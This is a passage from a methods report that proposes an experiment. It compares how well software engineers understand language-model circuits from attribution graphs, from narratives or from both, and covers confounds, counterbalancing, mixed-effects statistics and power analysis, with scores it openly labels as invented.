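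Study time is hard to hold equal because it depends partly on the format. In *Graphionale*, people spent 28 seconds on each visual puzzle with the diagram and 37 seconds with the text, and did worse with the diagram. If the diagram made them feel that they had understood sooner, the shorter study time is one of its effects, and a statistical correction for time would hide that effect. A fixed time limit, however, penalises whichever format takes longer to read. The examiner could randomly give readers of each format either a short limit or a generous one, which would show whether a format is slow to read or simply unclear. Using a single limit could be misleading, since in Beagle's experiment with pictures and text, the picture group's overall lead appeared only at the shortest study time.

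A fair comparison must also account for training, because every participant can read a paragraph but few will have seen an attribution graph. People misread unfamiliar diagrams in predictable ways. For example, Ainsworth describes learners who see a hill-shaped curve on a graph of speed against time and think it shows a car slowing down as it goes over a hill. A newcomer to circuits might think a long arrow means a strong influence, or that a box near the top represents a later event.

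Choudhry, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Once Upon A Time In Visualization*, taught participants to read causal diagrams from three simple examples and kept a key to the symbols on every page. In a study of circuits, the examples should come from a circuit other than the one being tested, and readers should pass a short quiz before the test begins. Readers of the narrative need a lesson of the same length, because a lesson on arrows also teaches people what features are and how they influence one another. If only the graph group received it, that group would start with an advantage.

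One format can easily be more interactive than the other without anyone noticing. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' study, people could expand the diagram's branches and hover over its boxes to read more, but they could do neither with the text. They rated the expanding branches highest of the diagram's four design features, at 5.7 out of 7, so some of the diagram's effect may have come from its controls. The simplest remedy is to use still images, as Choudhry and colleagues did. An examiner could instead give both formats similar tools. Choudhry and colleagues suggest ways to make a narrative interactive, such as highlighting every mention of an event when the reader points to one.

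Tools that let readers intervene on the model create a difference in information, not format, because someone who switches off the Texas feature and sees the answer change has learned a fact that the other group never had.

### What the combined format adds

The combined Dallas explanation adds a diagram to the narrative, but it also gives most of the facts twice, takes longer to read, and uses numbers to match each phrase to its arrow. If its readers do best, any of these differences could be the reason, and comparing it with the graph alone and the narrative alone will not show which of them it was.

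The same doubt applies to experiments that compare words alone with words and pictures, because the second group has more to study. Mayer has a better-controlled result on how words and pictures are arranged. In one set of experiments, all the students received the same animation and narration three times, either together or one after the other. Over six comparisons, the groups that received them together produced a median of 53 per cent more solutions. The printed versions had a higher median, 74 per cent over four comparisons, but they were less well matched. In the lightning lessons, the coordinated pictures had captions copied from the text, so readers saw some of the words twice, while the other group's pictures had no words. The group without captions had more study time, so lack of time does not explain its lower scores.

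For circuits, extra groups could separate the possible causes.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Narrative told twice v. narrative told once | The effect of repetition and extra reading |
| Combined v. narrative told twice | Whether a diagram adds more than a second telling |
| Combined v. graph drawn twice | Whether prose adds more than a second drawing |
| Combined with numbers v. the same diagram and prose on separate pages, without numbers | Whether linking the two matters |

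The second telling should differ from the first, because readers would skip a copy. One could go from the prompt to the answer and the other from the answer back to the prompt. The second drawing could run down the page instead of across it. Every comparison except the first should give readers equal time to study each version, and no version should include a fact that the others lack.

If the budget allows only one extra group, that group should probably receive the narrative told twice. Many circuit explanations already include prose, and their writers need to know whether a diagram is worth adding.

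Some readers given both a diagram and prose will use only one of them. All 24 people in Deng and colleagues' second study used the graph or its interactive values to orient themselves, but 22 complained of problems such as length, repetition or jargon, and one never opened the story. An experimenter can record what people consult by putting the diagram and the prose on separate tabs, but then readers can't see them side by side. Eye-tracking allows them to stay side by side but costs more.

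### With the explanation in view or removed

An examiner must also decide whether readers can see the explanation during the test. If a question asks whether Texas affects the output directly, readers with the graph in front of them can look for arrow 6, so the question measures how well they look up a fact. It measures what they learned only if the explanation has been taken away. Harder questions require reasoning in both cases, but readers who can see the explanation don't also have to hold the circuit in mind.

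Letting readers look back at an explanation while they answer questions can affect whether one format works better than another, as it did when Rawshan and colleagues compared rules and weights. Studies of diagrams differ in whether they allow this, which makes their findings harder to combine. Schnotz and Bannert's students could not look back, whereas Choudhry and colleagues printed the diagram on the same page as the questions.

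Whether readers should keep the explanation during the test depends on how they would use it in practice. An engineer tracing a fault will have the graph on the screen, so a test for engineers should leave it there and record how long each answer takes. Without a time measure, nearly everyone may eventually find the answer in a circuit with nine arrows, producing another ceiling effect. Someone who reads reports on a model and then has to decide which behaviours to worry about relies on what they remember and can reason with, because people do not go back to a diagram to check for a danger that has not occurred to them. A test for these readers should take the explanation away, and a delay of several days would make it more realistic. The same applies to members of the public who read a company's summary once.

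A study can test readers both from memory and with the explanation open if the memory test comes first, since rereading the explanation teaches them more. The two tests should use different but equally hard questions. Readers who fail from memory and succeed with the explanation open can use it but have not learned it. Readers who fail both tests may have misread the explanation, or their version may lack the fact, so it is worth checking the inventory again.

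### Which readers to recruit

In three of Mayer's experiments, students read about machines with or without illustrations. How much the illustrations helped depended heavily on what the students already knew.

| Lesson | Advantage for readers with little prior knowledge | Advantage for readers with more |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 87% | 15% |
| Pumps | 69% | 8% |
| Generators | 52% | 11% |

Mayer's explanation is that people who know how pistons and valves work can picture them from the words alone. Some of the contrast may arise because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a higher score. But this could explain the whole contrast only if knowledgeable readers had produced roughly five to nine times as many solutions from plain text as less knowledgeable readers did, which is hard to believe.

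Mayer also reports a difference by spatial ability, which two experiments measured with paper tests of mental rotation and paper folding. Students with high spatial ability produced 43 and 57 per cent more solutions when words and pictures came together than when they came one after the other, while students with low spatial ability produced 7 and 0 per cent more. All the students had both words and pictures, so these results don't show whether people with high spatial ability gain more from having a picture at all. The numbered links in the combined Dallas explanation may likewise mainly help readers who can hold the diagram in mind while they read. The effect could be weaker for circuits, because a diagram of labelled boxes has no moving parts to imagine.

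Interpretability researchers are the hardest group to predict. They know how language models work, so on Mayer's account they should gain little from adding a graph to a narrative. Ainsworth likewise predicts that a representation that supports novices will be unnecessary for experts, or even hinder them. In Delarue and colleagues' study, the advantage of text over graphs was especially large among more expert users. But circuit researchers regularly read attribution graphs in their work, and this fluency could outweigh those effects. Many already know the Dallas circuit, so they would need to be tested on an unpublished one.

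Software engineers are probably a better choice for a study of oversight tools. They are used to diagrams of how data moves through a program, and most have no special knowledge of features or circuits. Lay readers would benefit most from a diagram if Mayer's results carry over, but a drawing of a pump needs far less explanation than an attribution graph. Without training, lay readers' scores would mostly show whether they could read the notation.

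A study that recruits more than one of these groups should assign formats at random within each group and report the results separately. It should also measure relevant knowledge and spatial ability before anyone sees an explanation, because an explanation could affect how people rate their own knowledge.

A fair comparison should also measure readers' motivation. In *Graphionale*, people who enjoy effortful thinking followed the model's wrong answers on verbal puzzles about 20 percentage points less often with the diagram than with text. The diagram made no reliable difference for the other participants. People who volunteer for a study of neural networks may well enjoy such thinking more than employees who would have to read circuit graphs at work.

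## A study that could compare graph, narrative and combined explanations

Nobody has run the experiment proposed below, and all the scores given for it are invented. It would test whether people understand circuits better from a graph, a narrative or both, and whether the answer holds for many circuits.

### Choosing the measures

| Measure | Can readers do well without grasping the mechanism? | Does it favour a format? | Is there an objective key? | Cost |
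|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Yes, by repeating the explanation | Often: questions may look like one explanation | Yes: the explanation itself | Low: a few minutes per reader |
| Transfer | Less easily, though background knowledge helps | Somewhat: prose supplies sentences to reuse | Partly: markers must judge open answers | High: slow to write and mark |
| Forward simulation | Yes, from world knowledge or a wrong rule | Little: the answer is a word | Yes: the model's output | Moderate: readers need many explained prompts |
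| Counterfactual simulation | Yes, with a rule such as "name the state's capital" | Little, for the same reason | Yes, if the explanation implies an answer | Low: one explained prompt is enough |
| Intervention prediction | Sometimes, by following arrows | Yes with the graph in view, less without it | Yes: the result of the intervention | Moderate: researchers must run each intervention |
| Ratings | Yes: people can feel that they understand | Possibly: a familiar format may feel clearer | No | Very low: one click |
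| Automated grades | Yes: no person has to understand anything | Possibly: a program can read arrows as a list | Sometimes: some grades use only a checklist | Very low: no readers |

Ratings and automated grades are easy enough to collect in any study, but they can't show which format is better. Shymanski and colleagues' participants were equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations, Hong and Roth's two automated readers could give different results about which explanations helped, and Mahale's checklist didn't cover whether narratives were true.

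Retention scores can fail to show differences in understanding, as in Mayer and Anderson's 1992 experiment. Beagle also found that people recognised material better in the form they had studied. Output predictions are easy to mark, as in Hase and Bansal's tests, but when Baer and colleagues gave readers correct explanations, about half of the best predictors did not name the right pattern. Transfer questions are harder to answer by rote, and Childress's judges agreed closely on the marks, but the answers take a long time to write and mark.

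Intervention prediction is the best main outcome, because it directly tests whether readers understand causes, and researchers can find the right answer by experiment. Readers should answer once the explanation is off the screen, so that they can't simply follow the arrows. The study also needs a no-explanation condition, because people may do better than chance without one, as they did in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment.

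Transfer is the second outcome, because open questions can reveal reasoning that multiple-choice questions miss. Retention is only a check on whether people read the explanation. If they remember almost nothing of a narrative, their low scores on the other measures may mean that they did not read it properly.

### Circuits and readers

The study uses 32 circuits and 256 readers. It needs many circuits because the best format may differ between circuits. The researchers first decide which circuits they want to draw conclusions about, such as those involved in factual recall, arithmetic or acronyms in short prompts. They then trace prompts of that kind in open models, leaving out published examples that readers might know.

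The software that Hanna and colleagues released can do most of the technical work on models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Choosing and interpreting the circuits would take longer. If a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight, as Lindsey and colleagues reported for their method, the researchers would need about 128 prompts to obtain 32 circuits, or 256 hours of expert work at two hours per graph. They should publish the number of prompts they rejected, since the results would apply only to circuits that experts can explain.

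The researchers write all three versions of each explanation from one inventory of nodes and links. They draft intervention questions, run the interventions and keep eight questions for which the explanation correctly predicts the model's behavior. Readers then can't lose marks because of an error in the circuit, but their scores will overstate how well they could predict the model in general.

Each reader studies four circuits, one in each of four conditions: graph, narrative, combined and no explanation. Studying all 32 circuits would take about eight hours, so the researchers divide them into eight sets of four and give each set to 32 readers. The table shows the plan for one set.

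| Readers | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C | Circuit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Graph | Narrative | Combined | None |
| 9–16 | Narrative | Combined | None | Graph |
| 17–24 | Combined | None | Graph | Narrative |
| 25–32 | None | Graph | Narrative | Combined |

Every circuit appears in every condition, so an easy circuit can't give one format an advantage. Every reader also tries every condition, so differences in general ability cancel out. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, call this design counterbalanced. They recommend dividing the material among groups of participants when each response takes a lot of effort, because the study can then cover more material without giving any participant more work.

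They also warn that experience in one condition can affect performance in the next. A reader who sees a graph first may picture the next narrative as boxes and arrows. Randomizing the order spreads this effect across the formats but does not remove it. As a check, the researchers can repeat the comparison using only the first circuit each reader saw, although this leaves only a quarter of the data.

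### What each reader does

The readers are software engineers with no experience of circuit research. Each session takes about 75 minutes and begins with 15 minutes of training on features, interventions and arrows, using circuits that do not appear in the test. After a short quiz, readers go through the following steps for each of their four circuits:

1. They study the explanation for five minutes. In the no-explanation condition, they see only the prompt and the model's answer.
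2. The explanation disappears, and they write down every step they remember. They skip this in the no-explanation condition.
3. They answer eight intervention questions by choosing "more likely", "less likely" or "about the same".
4. They answer two transfer questions, one about a fault and one about a redesign.

Each reader answers four of the eight intervention questions in words only and four with a picture of the boxes that the question mentions, without arrows. Every question has both forms, and half of the readers in each cell of the plan receive each form, so that differences in difficulty between questions do not favour either form. One transfer question is verbal and the other pictorial. Within each form, two intervention questions concern a single link and two concern a chain of links, because graphs may suit questions about connections and narratives may suit questions about order.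 Across the test, each of the three answers is correct equally often.

The transfer questions produce 2,048 written answers. If two markers each spent a minute on every answer, they would need about 68 hours between them. The markers should not know which format the reader saw.

### The statistical model

Comparing average percentages would treat every answer as independent, although eight answers come from the same reader about the same circuit. It can also produce impossible confidence intervals. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives the example of an average of 90 per cent with an interval that extends to 115 per cent. Logistic regression avoids such intervals by modelling the logarithm of the odds that an answer is correct.

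Let $P$ be the probability that reader $r$ gives the right answer to item $i$ about circuit $c$ in format $f$, and let $x$ be $-\tfrac12$ for a verbal item and $+\tfrac12$ for a pictorial one. The model is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_f + \gamma x + \delta_f x + u_r + u_{rf} + v_c + v_{cf} + w_i + w_{if}.$$

| Term | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | The starting point: a typical reader of a narrative, averaged over both item forms |
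| $\beta_f$ | The effect of having a graph, both versions or no explanation instead of a narrative |
| $\gamma x$ | The effect of a picture in the question for narrative readers |
| $\delta_f x$ | The interaction: how far the effect of that picture differs for readers in another condition |
| $u_r$ | The reader's general ability |
| $u_{rf}$ | How much more or less this reader gains from a format than others do |
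| $v_c$ | How easy the circuit is |
| $v_{cf}$ | How much better or worse a format works for this circuit than for others |
| $w_i$ | How easy the item is |
| $w_{if}$ | How much better or worse a format works for this item than for others |

If $\beta_f$ for the graph is 0.44, for example, a graph raises a 60 per cent chance of a right answer to 70 per cent. The terms starting with $u$, $v$ and $w$ are random effects. The model treats the readers, circuits and items as samples from larger populations and estimates how widely each effect varies. Since each reader sees only one circuit per format, $u_{rf}$ also includes how unusually easy or hard that reader found that circuit. Transfer answers are scored in points rather than as right or wrong, so they need a linear model with the same terms.

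Keeping only $u_r$, $v_c$ and $w_i$ would simplify the model and still allow for able readers and easy circuits, but it would assume that a format has the same effect everywhere. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) found in simulations that this simplification can produce very high rates of false positives when effects vary. If the software can't estimate the full model, the researchers may have to drop a term, but they should keep $v_{cf}$ because it shows whether a result extends beyond the circuits in the study.

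Suppose graphs beat narratives by 10 percentage points on average over all circuits of a certain kind, and the difference has a standard deviation of 15 points across circuits. If the differences are normally distributed, narratives would still do better on about a quarter of the circuits. A study of the Dallas circuit with 10,000 readers could measure the difference for that circuit very precisely, but could not show whether the circuit was typical. With only one circuit, a study cannot separate $v_{cf}$ from $\beta_f$.

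Psychologists have faced the same problem with words. According to Barr and colleagues, Clark argued in 1973 that words and sentences have their own peculiarities, as participants do, so a result from one list of words may not hold for another. *The generalizability crisis* argues that most psychologists still don't treat their stimuli as a sample, even when they clearly intend to draw conclusions about other stimuli.

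### From raw scores to a comparison

Each condition yields 256 × 8 = 2,048 answers to intervention questions. Suppose that graph readers get 1,434 of them right, or 70 per cent. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses. If readers know a share $K$ of the answers and choose at random among $m$ options for the rest, the share they get right is

$$P = K + \frac{1-K}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{P - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

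With three options and $P$ = 0.70, $K$ is 0.55. The table applies this correction to a full set of invented results.

| Invented results (per cent) | Verbal items | Pictorial items | Average | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Narrative | 62 | 58 | 60 | 40 |
| Graph | 64 | 76 | 70 | 55 |
| Combined | 72 | 76 | 74 | 61 |

Corrected scores are easier to interpret, but the correction can't change which format scores highest. It multiplies every difference by the same factor, so the graph's lead over the narrative grows from 10 points to 15 and its margin of error grows in proportion. The statistical model should therefore use the raw answers. Correction matters more when tests have different numbers of options, because the score expected from guessing then differs between them. A score of 70 per cent on two-way choices, for example, corresponds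 to a $K$ of only 0.40.

Individual scores can be negative. A reader with two right answers out of eight scores −12.5 per cent, which means they were unlucky. The researchers should leave such scores as they are, because replacing them with zero would raise the averages of the weakest groups most.

The formula also assumes that readers either know an answer or guess at random. In practice, they may rule out one of the options or get a hint from the question. In the example, the group without an explanation scores 10 per cent even after the correction. Subtracting that baseline leaves gains of 30 points for the narrative, 45 for the graph and 51 for the combination.

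The columns for the two item forms show that the graph leads the narrative by 2 raw points on verbal items and by 18 on pictorial ones, an interaction of 16 points. Most of the graph's overall lead therefore comes from questions that resemble a graph. The combined version leads the narrative by at least 10 points on both forms.

### How many circuits and readers

Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. Judd and colleagues give a formula for counterbalanced studies that takes account of both participants and materials. Adapted to readers who study one circuit per format, it becomes

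$$t = \frac{D}{\sqrt{\dfrac{2\sigma^2 + s_r^2}{p} + \dfrac{s_c^2}{q}}},$$

where $p$ is the number of readers, $q$ is the number of circuits and $t$ is roughly the average test statistic to expect. The other quantities, in percentage points, have to come from earlier studies or informed guesses:

- $D$ = 10 is the smallest difference worth detecting. Baer and colleagues used the same margin, which was equivalent to two extra mistakes in 20 trials.
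- $\sigma$ = 24 is the spread in readers' scores on one circuit. In Baer and colleagues' group with fully correct explanations, the standard deviation was 23.7.
- $s_r$ = 10 is the spread between readers in the true difference between two formats. This is a guess.
- $s_c$ = 15 is the spread between circuits in that difference. This is also a guess, though not an extravagant one: in Schnotz and Bannert's experiment, the carpet diagrams led by 12 points on one kind of question and trailed by 15 on the other.

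Assuming too small a spread can leave a study with too few participants for a clear result. Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 but found a larger one, which probably contributed to their inconclusive comparison between explanations that were 100 and 85 per cent correct.

The formula gives a $t$ of 2.90 for 256 readers and 32 circuits. The table converts $t$ values into power at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

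| Power to detect 10 points | 8 circuits | 16 circuits | 32 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 readers | 32% | 52% | 68% |
| 256 readers | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 512 readers | 36% | 65% | 89% |
| Unlimited readers | 37% | 70% | 95% |

With eight circuits, no number of readers would be enough. Extra readers reduce only the first term under the square root, and the variation between circuits remains. Judd and colleagues found a similar limit in their calculations and cite a field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge.

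A popular rule of thumb, from *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018), is to collect at least 1,600 observations per condition in reaction-time experiments where each participant takes part in every condition. Following it would not prevent this problem, because a version of the study with 256 readers and only eight circuits would have 2,048 observations per condition, as the proposed study does, but its power would be 35 per cent. The rule assumes a reasonable balance between participants and stimuli, with at least 20 of each in the paper's examples.

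Brysbaert and Stevens warn that standard programs designed for studies with one source of random variation can mislead researchers whose studies have two. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used the program G\*Power to calculate a sample size of 286 people. The inputs the paper lists include the expected effect and the desired power, but not how much the effect varies between stimuli.

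The figure of 256 depends heavily on the guess about circuits. If $s_c$ were 10 points, power would be about 94 per cent, and if it were 20, only about 65. The researchers should therefore run a pilot study and then simulate the full experiment. They would generate artificial answers with a known difference between formats, fit the logistic model, and count how often they detected the difference. *Language Experience Influences Sociolinguistic Development* used this method for right-or-wrong data on how well people understood speech. It took the variation from 30 pilot participants, simulated 1,000 datasets for each sample size, and found that a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 points required 70 people per condition. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* provides code for simulations of this kind.

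A simulation also has to include variation in effects. In *Internet-based language production research with overt articulation*, the initial calculation left out variation in the effect between items and estimated that 36 participants would give 80 per cent power. A later simulation, which included that variation and used the experiment's own data, estimated power at only 72 per cent for one task and 60 per cent for the other, even with 96 participants. Adding items looked more useful than adding observations for each person.

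### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

The researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before collecting data, because with three formats, two item forms and two main outcomes, they could otherwise search the results for a comparison that favours one format. In the rules below, one format "leads" another if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely above zero. To limit false positives, the researchers first test whether the three formats differ at all, and compare pairs only if that test finds a difference.

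| Result for intervention prediction | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The graph leads the narrative overall and on verbal items | Graphs convey these circuits better than narratives |
| The narrative leads the graph overall and on pictorial items | Narratives convey them better than graphs |
| The combined version leads both the graph and the narrative | The combination is best |
| One format leads on single links and the other on chains | The answer depends on the task |
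| A format leads only on items that resemble it | The match between test and explanation may account for the lead |
| The whole interval for a difference lies between −10 and +10 points | Any difference is too small to matter much |
| No format leads the no-explanation condition | The study can't rank the formats |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

The first two rules require the winner to lead on the form of question that should suit it least. This reduces the risk of declaring a false winner but makes a real lead harder to establish. If the graph's true lead were 10 points on both forms, the chance of detecting it on verbal questions alone would be about 75 per cent. An interval, such as one from 1 to 8 points, can also satisfy two rules, in which case the researchers should report a real but small lead.

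Under the assumptions used for the sample size, each overall difference has a margin of error of about 7 points. In the invented results, the graph leads the narrative overall by between 3 and 17 points. But its 2-point lead on verbal items is well within the margin of error, so these results would not justify concluding that graphs are better in general. The combined version leads the narrative by 14 points. Its 4-point lead over the graph has a range of −3 to 11, so it is unclear whether adding the narrative to the graph helps.

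A fifth condition that presents the narrative twice would show whether the combined explanation did better only because of repetition. Brysbaert and Stevens advise increasing the number of observations in proportion to the number of conditions. Each reader would therefore study a fifth circuit, which would add about 15 minutes to the session, and the researchers would have to regroup the circuits into sets of five.

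The transfer scores can strengthen or qualify the main result. If graphs lead on both interventions and transfer, the evidence for them is stronger than it would be from either outcome alone. If graphs lead on interventions but narratives lead on transfer, the better format depends on the task. A lead on one outcome and an inconclusive result on the other are not enough to show that the better format depends on the task.

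Braithwaite and Goldstone (2013), in *Flexibility in data interpretation*, asked people to detect different kinds of effect in the same experimental data, shown as line graphs or tables. People worked more efficiently with graphs than with tables, but their performance also varied more from task to task. If the same is true of circuit graphs, they may be the better choice for someone who knows in advance which question they need to answer.

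The researchers can use retention scores to interpret one format's lead over another, but they should not exclude readers based on those scores. A format may itself cause poor recall, and dropping readers who remembered little would hide that effect. If narrative readers remember far fewer links than graph readers, the graph readers may do better on interventions because they remember the parts of the circuit better. If both groups remember the links equally well, the graph readers' lead more likely comes from how easily they can reason with what they remember.
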